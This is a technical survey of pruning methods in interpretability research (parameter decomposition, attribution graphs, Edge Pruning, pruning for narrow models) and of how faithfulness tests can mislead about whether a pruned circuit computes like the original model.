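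Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) had nonzero importance at each position in a text.

How well the decomposed model predicts text depends on the masks. The last column of the table gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss as the decomposed model. Every row except the first leaves out the leftover weights.

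| Version | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23 nats compared with the original. Random masks do less harm because they leave the rest on at about half strength. The discarded subcomponents evidently help the model somewhat, since the second, third and fourth rows would match if these subcomponents were unnecessary.

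The 2.1% also measures something different from the density of the pruned one-layer model, which used the same weights for every input. Here the 205 subcomponents change from position to position, and all 9,972 are needed to cover the whole dataset. Storing all of them takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices, so the full description may be no shorter than the original 28 million weights. But someone explaining one prediction can ignore most of the subcomponents.

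### Comparison with transcoders and attention heads

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers with each method's sparse versions. VPD lost less accuracy at the same sparsity under three ways of counting active parts. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's output, whereas the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer did better in every case, although it still did better on objectives it had not been trained on. A language model rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored.

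VPD's advantage is clearer when the number of available parts grows. As transcoders grew from 4,000 to 32,000 features, they used nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents at every size over an eightfold range. Random and adversarial removal discourages this kind of splitting in VPD. If training replaced one mechanism with ten specialised copies and marked one copy as necessary on each input, the other nine would be active at unpredictable strengths and distort the output.

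Subcomponents also help describe attention behaviour that is spread across heads. In the model's second attention layer, VPD used 15 subcomponents for the queries and 48 for the keys. Each head's attention score is then a sum over 720 query-key pairs, and the strength of each pair depends on the distance between the two tokens. Most of these subcomponents have weight in all six heads. One pair raises attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one, in several heads at once. A circuit whose smallest parts are whole heads would split this one behaviour among several nodes.

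### Compute, settings and leftover interference

Rank-one subcomponents solved APD's memory problem, but training still takes a lot of compute. Each VPD step runs the model with random masks, runs it several more times to find adversarial masks, and trains a network to predict the importances. The largest model in these three studies has 67 million parameters, and production models are thousands of times larger.

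SPD is easier to tune than APD, but its results still depend on the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one input feature activated many subcomponents when the penalty was too small. When it was too large, the importances fell well below 1, and the output matrix of rank 50 broke into roughly one piece for each function. In the formula for *g*, raising β from 0.02 to 0.5 likewise lowers the importance from 0.97 to 0.25 for a subcomponent that contributes 1. VPD has five loss terms, each with a weight to set, and its designers are not confident that their choice of losses is the best.

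After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original language model was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it was 25 nats, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. This may mean the decomposition is wrong, or that the search has combined thousands of tiny interferences between components that never add up in ordinary use, like the contributions of 0.01 in the earlier example. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that demanding complete robustness would rule out short descriptions that are nearly correct, but they have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make.

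The subcomponents also still interact in the residual stream and at the MLP neurons. The 205 active at one position form about 21,000 pairs. Many pairs have no direct connection, but their effects on a shared neuron do not simply add up. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to trace how one subcomponent influences another. The resulting graphs show where information flows, but nobody can calculate the model's output from them without running the original model.

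## What pruned networks are used for

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork suggested that a heavily pruned network might be simple enough for people to recover its rules. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested a version of this idea on ResNet-50, a much larger network that classifies images. They counted its readable units with a method called network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled, for example as a wheel or a striped texture. A unit whose active regions overlap enough with one label counts as a detector for that concept. Pruning did not increase the number of readable units, which stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone and accuracy began to fall.

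Network dissection looks at what each unit responds to and ignores the connections between units. If pruning cut a wheel detector's inputs from 500 to 50, its wiring would be easier to follow, but network dissection would still count it as one detector. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) used a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons of small image classifiers into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Networks that had been trained and pruned were more clustered than randomly initialised ones, and often more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second comparison matters because any network with few connections is easier to divide. Someone still has to work out what each group does, because the clustering only shows which neurons belong together.

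Later researchers often rewrote a network in terms of features before pruning it, so that the surviving parts already had some meaning.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

Ameisen and colleagues use pruning to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model produces one token in response to one prompt. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The graph's nodes are the transcoder's active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They hold attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt, so each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

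Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Suppose an output token gets 0.7 of its input from feature F and 0.3 from feature G, and F gets half of its input from G. G's total influence on the output is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

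The default thresholds keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table compares different thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph, as opposed to error nodes and pruned nodes.

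| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned network that keeps 80% of the influence may not account for 80% of the output, because influence is measured in absolute values, which ignore how positive and negative inputs cancel. For example, if an output token receives inputs of 6, −5 and 1, its total is 2. The first two inputs have 92% of the influence, so pruning removes the third, which halves the total to 1.

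Ameisen and colleagues focused on single prompts because they found most global connections between features hard to understand. Virtual weights contain interference and leave out effects that pass through attention, which depend on where each head attends. On a single prompt, only the active features appear in the graph and the attention patterns are known. The disadvantage is that the graph describes only that prompt.

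One compromise is to use a narrow set of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers took 10,000 prompts for adding two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense.

The graph for 36 + 59 shows how such diagrams can be useful. One set of paths estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Doing the same to the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6, so the explanation is good but incomplete.

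In other cases the graph leaves out the interesting step. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the first "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of error nodes on the scrambled words, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

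The influence score was a more accurate predictor of how ablating a feature affects the output than the feature's activation or its direct edges to the output. There is less evidence about the finished diagrams, which researchers simplify further by grouping similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

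### Pruning before interpreting

Reading a graph also requires a description of each feature. Researchers can have a language model write one from passages that activate the feature, but this becomes expensive with hundreds of thousands of features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) propose pruning first and describing only the features that remain. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B with publicly available cross-layer transcoders, using the IOI and docstring tasks.

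Their basic score is attribution patching applied to features. If a feature's activation at some token position changes by Δ*a* between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and *W*ₛ is the vector it writes at a later point *s* in the network, then

score = Σₛ (Δ*a* *W*ₛ) · ∇ₛ*L*,

where ∇ₛ*L* is the gradient of the output measure at that point. For each prompt, they keep the *K* feature occurrences with the largest absolute scores. An occurrence is one feature at one token position.

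A second version adjusts the ranking near the cutoff to catch features that matter mainly in combination. If *M* is the amount of the original behaviour that a set of features restores, the extra effect of a pair is

*M*(both) − *M*(first alone) − *M*(second alone).

The method tests each borderline feature with eight features that rank well above the cutoff. A positive result raises the borderline feature's score, while a negative result, which suggests redundancy, leaves it unchanged. In Llama, this kept a feature for tokens beginning with J that would otherwise have been cut, and that feature strengthened a later one for given names.

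Pruning appears to make describing a network's features much cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that writing and testing one description costs about 2.35 cents. An average prompt has about 4,200 active feature occurrences in Llama, so describing them all would cost about $98, while describing 100 would cost at most $2.35. Over 2,000 prompts, the occurrences they kept came from about 4,400 different features, which would cost $103 to describe. Describing all 524,288 features in the transcoder would cost about $12,300. These figures are calculated from token counts and prices. The last comparison also overstates the savings, because a full set of descriptions could be reused for every later task.

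The table shows the average KL divergence, in nats, between the original Llama model's output and the pruned version's on IOI for each of the smaller sets. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with coefficients from another attribution method.

| How features were chosen | *K* = 50 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 200 | *K* = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Gradient score, adjusted for pairs | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
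| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 0.87 |

The gradient score clearly beats choosing the most active features, but it is nearly tied with relevance patching. Patching one feature at a time works well for the first 50 features and then hardly improves. Only about 255 feature occurrences per Llama prompt had any effect when patched alone, probably because other features compensated for the missing one, so the rest of that ranking is close to random. Patching one feature at a time also took about 200 hours of computing for 2,000 prompts, compared with roughly 24 for the gradient scores.

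A set of 100 is easy to describe but leaves out most of the behaviour. On IOI in Llama, the gradient score's top 100 restored 34% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, and its top 800 restored 76%. Smaller sets can also omit parts that a reader would want to see. On a prompt about Arthur and Ruby having an argument, the top 100 included a feature that responds to "and" between two names, but the top 50 did not.

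The pair adjustment at *K* = 50 matches the plain gradient score at *K* = 75, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduces the work of interpretation by a third. But *K* counts feature occurrences on one prompt, while the work depends on how many different features need descriptions across all prompts. The same feature can occur at several positions and on many prompts, so a third fewer occurrences need not mean a third fewer descriptions.

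Their comparison with random selection is harder to interpret. They report that a random sample of active features needs about 4,000 occurrences to match the gradient score's top 100, and infer that most active features are irrelevant to the task. But 4,000 is about 95% of the active occurrences on an average Llama prompt. A random sample of that size would usually contain about 95 of the top 100 and nearly all the other active occurrences, so it is surprising that it does no better.

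Chen and colleagues also expected the features relevant to a task to be easier to interpret than features in general. They had a language model test the descriptions of features, for instance by writing new text from a description and checking whether the feature responded. With 50 occurrences per prompt, the pair adjustment scored highest on this test for both models and both tasks. But they compared only sets of features chosen by different pruning methods and included no sample of ordinary features, so the experiment doesn't test their expectation.

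### Comparing two ways of prompting Code Llama

Pruning can also help researchers compare how one model handles two situations. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning, which trains an on/off switch for every edge, to study Code Llama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They compared instruction prompting, where the prompt states what to do, with few-shot prompting, a form of in-context learning where the prompt gives a few solved examples instead (three in this study).

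They pruned the model separately for each kind of prompt, which produced two circuits that each left out more than 99.96% of the model's 3.87 million edges. They then tested both circuits, and a third made up of the edges those two shared, on both kinds of prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
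| Found with few-shot prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit is almost as accurate as the full model on the prompts used to find it, but it gives the same answer as the full model on only about 90% of the expressions. The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller one, while two random sets of these sizes would be expected to share less than one edge. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. However, accuracy dropped when they swapped the circuits, which suggests that each kind of prompt also needs parts of its own.

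The overlap between two runs of Edge Pruning on the same kind of prompt would be a better baseline than random overlap, which is easy to beat. Of the edges in either Code Llama circuit, 35% appear in both, compared with the usual 50% to 70% for repeated runs on one task in GPT-2 Small. Without repeated runs in Code Llama, it is unclear how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the prompts and how much from the search. The case study also doesn't compare Edge Pruning with another method. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, which may explain why there were so few runs.

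The conclusion is also limited because Edge Pruning uses corrupted prompts, so a circuit can leave out parts that handle whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common. For this task, both prompts presumably contain the same instruction or solved examples and differ only in the expression. If so, the shared edges show that the model evaluates expressions similarly in both cases, but not that it recognises the task similarly.

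The circuits have more than 1,000 edges and remain mostly unexplained. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a pair of attention heads in the few-shot circuit. In "True or False", the first head attends from "or" to the "True" before it. Two layers later, the second head attends from "False" back to "or" and reads the first head's output there. Together they could compute the value of the expression. The pattern also appears when a longer expression in brackets replaces "True", so the model may estimate the value of the bracketed part and check it later. They did not test this hypothesis by intervention, and unlike the bracket-counting circuit, it has not led to a confirmed prediction about the full model.

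### Turning a broad model into a narrow one

If a model's skills relied on separate parts of the network, researchers could keep the parts for one skill and delete the rest. The smaller model might be easier to understand and have fewer dangerous abilities. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates how far this works.

The first experiments used an artificial task in which the right answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. In one version, the input has six control bits and 18 data bits, and each control bit has its own three data bits. If only the first control bit is on, the network must output whether the number of ones among that bit's three data bits is odd. If the first three control bits are on, the count covers all nine of their data bits.

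Training a small network on the narrow skill alone may not work. In a larger version, where the combined task covers 16 data bits, 27 of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples when they were also trained on its four simpler parts, while none of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived, and that specialised models for real tasks often do learn from narrow data. The result is still a reason to start with a broad model and prune it.

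To prune a network, Michaud and colleagues score each neuron, together with all its incoming and outgoing weights, by how much removing it changes the average loss on the skill they want to keep:

score = |E[loss with the neuron] − E[loss without it]|.

For larger models, they score each neuron with a gradient estimate, |Σ θᵢ ∂*L*/∂θᵢ|, where the sum covers the neuron's weights θᵢ. They delete the neurons with the lowest scores. Because the score is an absolute value, this method can keep harmful neurons as well as helpful ones.

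They trained networks on two separate families of tasks and tried to keep the combined task from one family while removing the combined task from the other. Accuracy on the first task usually fell quickly as they pruned, though 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. In many networks, similar training could also partly restore the second task, even after they had pruned as far as the first task allowed. The two tasks evidently shared neurons, but the amount of sharing varied a great deal between random seeds, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted task.

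Extra training before pruning can separate the skills. Michaud and colleagues trained the network on the wanted task alone with a penalty called group lasso, minimising

*L* + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²),

where the inner sum covers the weights of one neuron *g* and the outer sum covers all the neurons. The penalty favours putting weight in fewer neurons. If two neurons each have weights with a total length of 1, they add 2 to the sum. One neuron with the same total of squared weights adds only √2, or about 1.41.

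After 10,000 steps of this training, they could remove more neurons without losing the wanted task, and further training no longer restored the other task at any level of pruning. Because they compared the result with the original network, this is good evidence that the penalty helped. But as with any retraining, the result is a poor guide to how skills were arranged in the original network.

One test compared pruning with other ways of making small models. The task was to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network needed fewer neurons or less data than training a small one from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the output of a large one. Only pruning consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

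In the most realistic test, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B for the narrow skill of predicting Python code and trained it further on Python files. For a given model size and amount of new data, this gave a lower loss than training from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model. The pruned model had an advantage because it inherited weights from the original's training on a huge amount of text, while the other models started with random weights. The comparison is still useful to someone who already has a broad model, but Michaud and colleagues call the result tentative and did not tune the training settings for each size. Pruning first and retraining afterwards was more efficient than using the group lasso penalty.

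After a moderate amount of further training, models pruned at random did about as well on Python as models that had lost the parts with the lowest scores. The advantage over distillation therefore doesn't show that the scores identify the parts responsible for Python. Those parts may be spread across the whole network, or the scores may be too crude to identify them. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so they don't know whether the models lost their other skills.

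## Testing whether a pruned network still computes the same way

Michaud and colleagues wanted a small model that predicts Python well, so a low loss was enough. People who prune a model to explain it also need evidence that the pruned version works the same way as the original.

The weakest claim about a pruned network is that it has the same average loss as the original. Suppose the original gives the right token a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, and the pruned network gives it 0.4 and 0.9. Both have an average loss of 0.51 nats, although their predictions differ on each prompt. A stronger claim is that the networks produce the same output on every input. But identical outputs can come from different computations, as in the XOR example, where a lookup table matched a two-step network on all 16 inputs. Using the pruned network to explain the original requires the strongest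 claim, that their internal computations are the same.

Researchers often use "faithful" for the weaker claims. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, calls a circuit faithful if its accuracy on a task is close to the full model's. Two circuits with little in common can both meet this standard.

### Scores for a circuit's output

Most studies of circuits measure how much of the original's performance the circuit recovers. Let *m* be a measure such as the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The usual score is

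faithfulness = (*m*(pruned) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(original) − *m*(corrupted)).

Here *m*(corrupted) is the result when every part of the model is ablated. If the replacement values come from a matched prompt, *m*(corrupted) equals the full model's result on that prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the original model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one. Chen and colleagues used this score and KL divergence to evaluate their pruned sets of transcoder features.

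Researchers usually average *m* over all the prompts before dividing, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Corrupted | Original | Pruned | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Average of the logit differences | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The pruned network is far too confident on prompt A and gives the wrong answer on prompt B, but its overall score is perfect.

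Khadka's KL-based score, 1 − KL(pruned) / KL(every edge cut), doesn't have this problem, because the divergence on a prompt is never negative.

If the two answers are the only possible tokens, the original network gives the right answer a probability of 0.982 on both prompts. The pruned network gives it 0.9999 on A and 0.27 on B, so the KL divergences are 0.072 and 1.205 nats, with an average of 0.639. Cutting every edge makes both answers equally likely, for a divergence of 0.603. The pruned network's KL-based score is therefore about −0.06, slightly worse than if every edge were cut.

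Scoring each prompt separately would also reveal the errors, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) defines faithfulness for a single pair of clean and corrupted prompts. However, dividing by the gap between the normal and corrupted scores on each prompt can give extreme values. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one question. It measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one multiple-choice question, Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.04 normally and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. Because the normal and corrupted scores were so close, the circuit's faithfulness was 2.15. On another question, the model scored 0.96 normally and 0.53 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored −0.13, giving a faithfulness of −1.57.

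They propose a bounded alternative,

1 − min(|*m*(original) − *m*(pruned)| / |*m*(original) − *m*(corrupted)|, 1).

This penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the original and for falling short of it. Both of these circuits score 0. However, a score of 0 no longer distinguishes a circuit that does nothing from one that does the opposite of the original. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, the measure of refusal moved towards compliance when a circuit for refusing harmful requests ran without the rest of the model. A bounded score would have recorded this reversal as 0.

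### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

All these scores test sufficiency, meaning whether the circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is ablated. A test of necessity ablates the circuit instead and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures both on the same scale, where an ideal circuit scores 1 by itself and the model without it scores 0. A third requirement, minimality, is that the circuit contains no parts it doesn't need.

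One test is not enough, because the full model is always sufficient and necessary. A circuit can also pass the necessity test because it contains something that every task requires, such as a part that keeps later activations in their normal range. A real circuit can fail the necessity test if a backup component takes over when the circuit is removed.

Khadka ran several tests on the seven behaviours that the pruning policy had not trained on. Ablating each circuit reduced the behaviour's score to between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means that none of the behaviour remains. Random circuits of the same size scored 0 in the sufficiency test. Earlier studies had identified the attention heads responsible for six of the behaviours. Khadka's circuits contained all of these heads for four behaviours and all but one for the other two.

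Finding the known heads is encouraging, but it can't replace a test of the circuit's behaviour, because a single missing node can break a circuit. *PAHQ* (2025) reports that Hanna and colleagues found circuits with 90% node overlap with a manually discovered one, but a faithfulness of only 0% or 51%.

### Formal tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into statistical tests. They applied the tests to the two compiled Tracr models and to four circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand: the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences in a small transformer.

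Their three strict tests work as follows:

- Equivalence compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If they are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time.
- Independence ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score still varies with the full model's score from prompt to prompt. If it does, some information about the task remains outside the circuit.
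- Minimality adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing an edge from one of these paths. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no larger effect than this, the edge is unnecessary.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
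| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the pruned network scores higher than the original and ignores by how much. In the invented example, the pruned network scores higher on prompt A and lower on prompt B, so it would pass on a dataset of such prompts. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail. A pass on equivalence or independence is also weak evidence on its own, because it means only that the test found no difference. A test with too few prompts will often miss a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

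Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests, because most random circuits of that size would still be missing something important. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of being included, a random circuit would have only a 12% chance of containing 20 particular edges. The random circuits in these tests were built from complete paths between input and output, which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem.

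In the necessity tests, ablating any of the four manual circuits did more damage than ablating an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. For IOI and greater-than, it also did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from matched prompts, but not when they were zeros. A possible explanation is that the rest of the model contains heads that work against the right answer. If ablating everything reduces the logit difference from 4 to 0, ablating only the helpful heads might reduce it to −3. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

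They removed about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges, with little effect on faithfulness. Studies that score search algorithms against these manual circuits therefore penalize an algorithm for correctly leaving out an unnecessary edge.

### How the ablation method changes the score

The researchers who found the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement on the same circuit with small changes to the method and got different scores.

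| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Divide on each prompt and then average | Much higher |

The original researchers described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions matches their hypothesis most closely. With that method, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

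The score depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the original model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In real data, a few IOI prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even leaving these aside, the upper and lower quartiles were up to 50 percentage points apart, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

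Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers define a circuit by its edges, they should test it by ablating edges. The replacement value has no single right answer because it partly determines what the task is. On IOI, a circuit tested with zeros has to determine that the next word should be a name, whereas one tested with means only has to select between the names.

The same ambiguity explains some of the poor results that Conmy and colleagues got with corrupted values in the compiled models. Their reference circuits included edges that the model needs when the replacements are zeros. Miller and colleagues tested three search methods, after changing two of them to rank edges instead of nodes. When they changed the reference circuits to the ones required with corrupted values, all three methods recovered them perfectly. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe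 their ablation method precisely and state which task they expect the circuit to do.

Later studies found similar effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different combinations of ablation method and metric find different, incomplete sets of IOI heads. It also cites a study in which circuits generalised poorly to prompts chosen to make them fail.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares circuits in image-classifying transformers before and after weight pruning. Under mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average, the circuits of a model with 90% of its weights removed needed 1.46 percentage points more of the model's nodes than the unpruned model's circuits. When the replacement values came from an image of another class, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With 70% of the weights removed, the pruned model's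 circuits were larger under either method, so pruning had not made the computation simpler.

*CircuitKIT* reports a more drastic change of method, which is to permanently delete the components outside the circuit. Among circuits chosen by ten methods of ranking components, those that were more faithful in ablation tests tended to keep less accuracy after deletion, with a rank correlation of −0.78. EAP-IG's ranking did well in ablation tests, but the model kept only 57% of its original accuracy after deletion, compared with 87% for plain EAP. One possible reason is that ablation can replace a component's output with realistic values from another prompt, while deletion removes the output entirely. The result comes from only ten methods, but it is a good reason not to use a faithfulness score to decide which components can safely be deleted.

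### Pruned circuits that work differently from the model

All these tests evaluate a circuit by its output. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori also compared the circuit's internals with the model's. He trained two-layer weight-sparse transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories and pruned them in almost the same way as Gao and colleagues did. The circuits were small, did their tasks well and looked interpretable, but he found several signs that they did not work like the original models.

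The clearest sign that a pruned network can compute differently from the original came from a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, although the original model had no reason to learn such a rule. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, a difference Drori found somewhat reassuring.

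Pruning can produce behaviour that was never in the model because there are so many possible subnetworks. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000. Many nodes carry information about gender, and a search can find a combination that happens to turn this information into "is" and "when" once all the other nodes are off. Drori cites earlier studies in which masking networks with random weights gave good performance on image tasks. Those networks had learned nothing, so the search for a mask must have supplied the solution. This goes further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, because these subnetworks performed well without any training.

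Another circuit did the ordinary pronoun task without an important step from the original model, in which one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit keeps this head's value nodes but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because those value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In a seven-token sentence, equal attention passes on a seventh of the name's signal, which is weaker but still has the right sign. Someone who read only this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

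Some nodes also changed function after pruning. On the simplified IOI task, the model must complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name. In the pruned model, one node in the circuit detects whether the first name is male or female and adjusts the prediction accordingly. In the original model, the same node's activation at the final token does not depend on the first name, so the node can't have this function there. In a third circuit, which tells questions from statements, one node separates the two in the pruned model but not in the original.

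In a third, milder example, one node is negative on female names after pruning, whereas in the original network it was positive on male names. The node distinguishes male from female names in both networks, and a constant shift could account for much of the difference. The other two nodes are stronger evidence that pruning changed the computation, because their original activations lack the information that the circuit uses.

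### A hundred pruning runs

Drori's most informative test used prompts that he had left out of pruning. In every IOI prompt he used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so a model could answer correctly with either of two rules. It could give the pronoun that matches the first name, or the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. When both names have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule correctly gives "him" but the second gives "her".

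The original model, which was 3,072 dimensions wide, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her", so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15 nats. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule.

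Using KL divergence as the pruning objective might not have prevented this. Circuits that follow different rules can produce the same probabilities on opposite-gender prompts, so comparing outputs on those prompts cannot tell them apart. Same-gender prompts can, but a researcher has to think of including them. Runs with identical settings also produced circuits that behaved very differently on new prompts, which is worrying.

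### The role of layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, may help explain how such small circuits still produce the right answer. Suppose the stream in the full model has length 10, and 20 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer. Their total of 2 becomes 0.2 after division. If a circuit keeps only five of these nodes and the stream shrinks to length 1, their total of 0.5 is unchanged by division. The final layer then receives a stronger signal than in the full model, even though the circuit has lost three-quarters of the original signal.

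Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in pruned models. He then froze the divisors at their values in the original model, which in this example would reduce the circuit's signal to 0.05. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing improved the results on same-gender prompts for the model with 3,072 dimensions but made them worse for one with 1,024, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them in all 100 runs, so one model may have had better settings by chance. Drori thinks researchers should freeze the divisors anyway, although this doesn't fully solve the problem.

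### What these results leave open

Drori stresses that his experiments show flaws in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The sparse models may well have readable computations that this algorithm fails to extract. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, so at least some explanations from pruned circuits hold in the full model.

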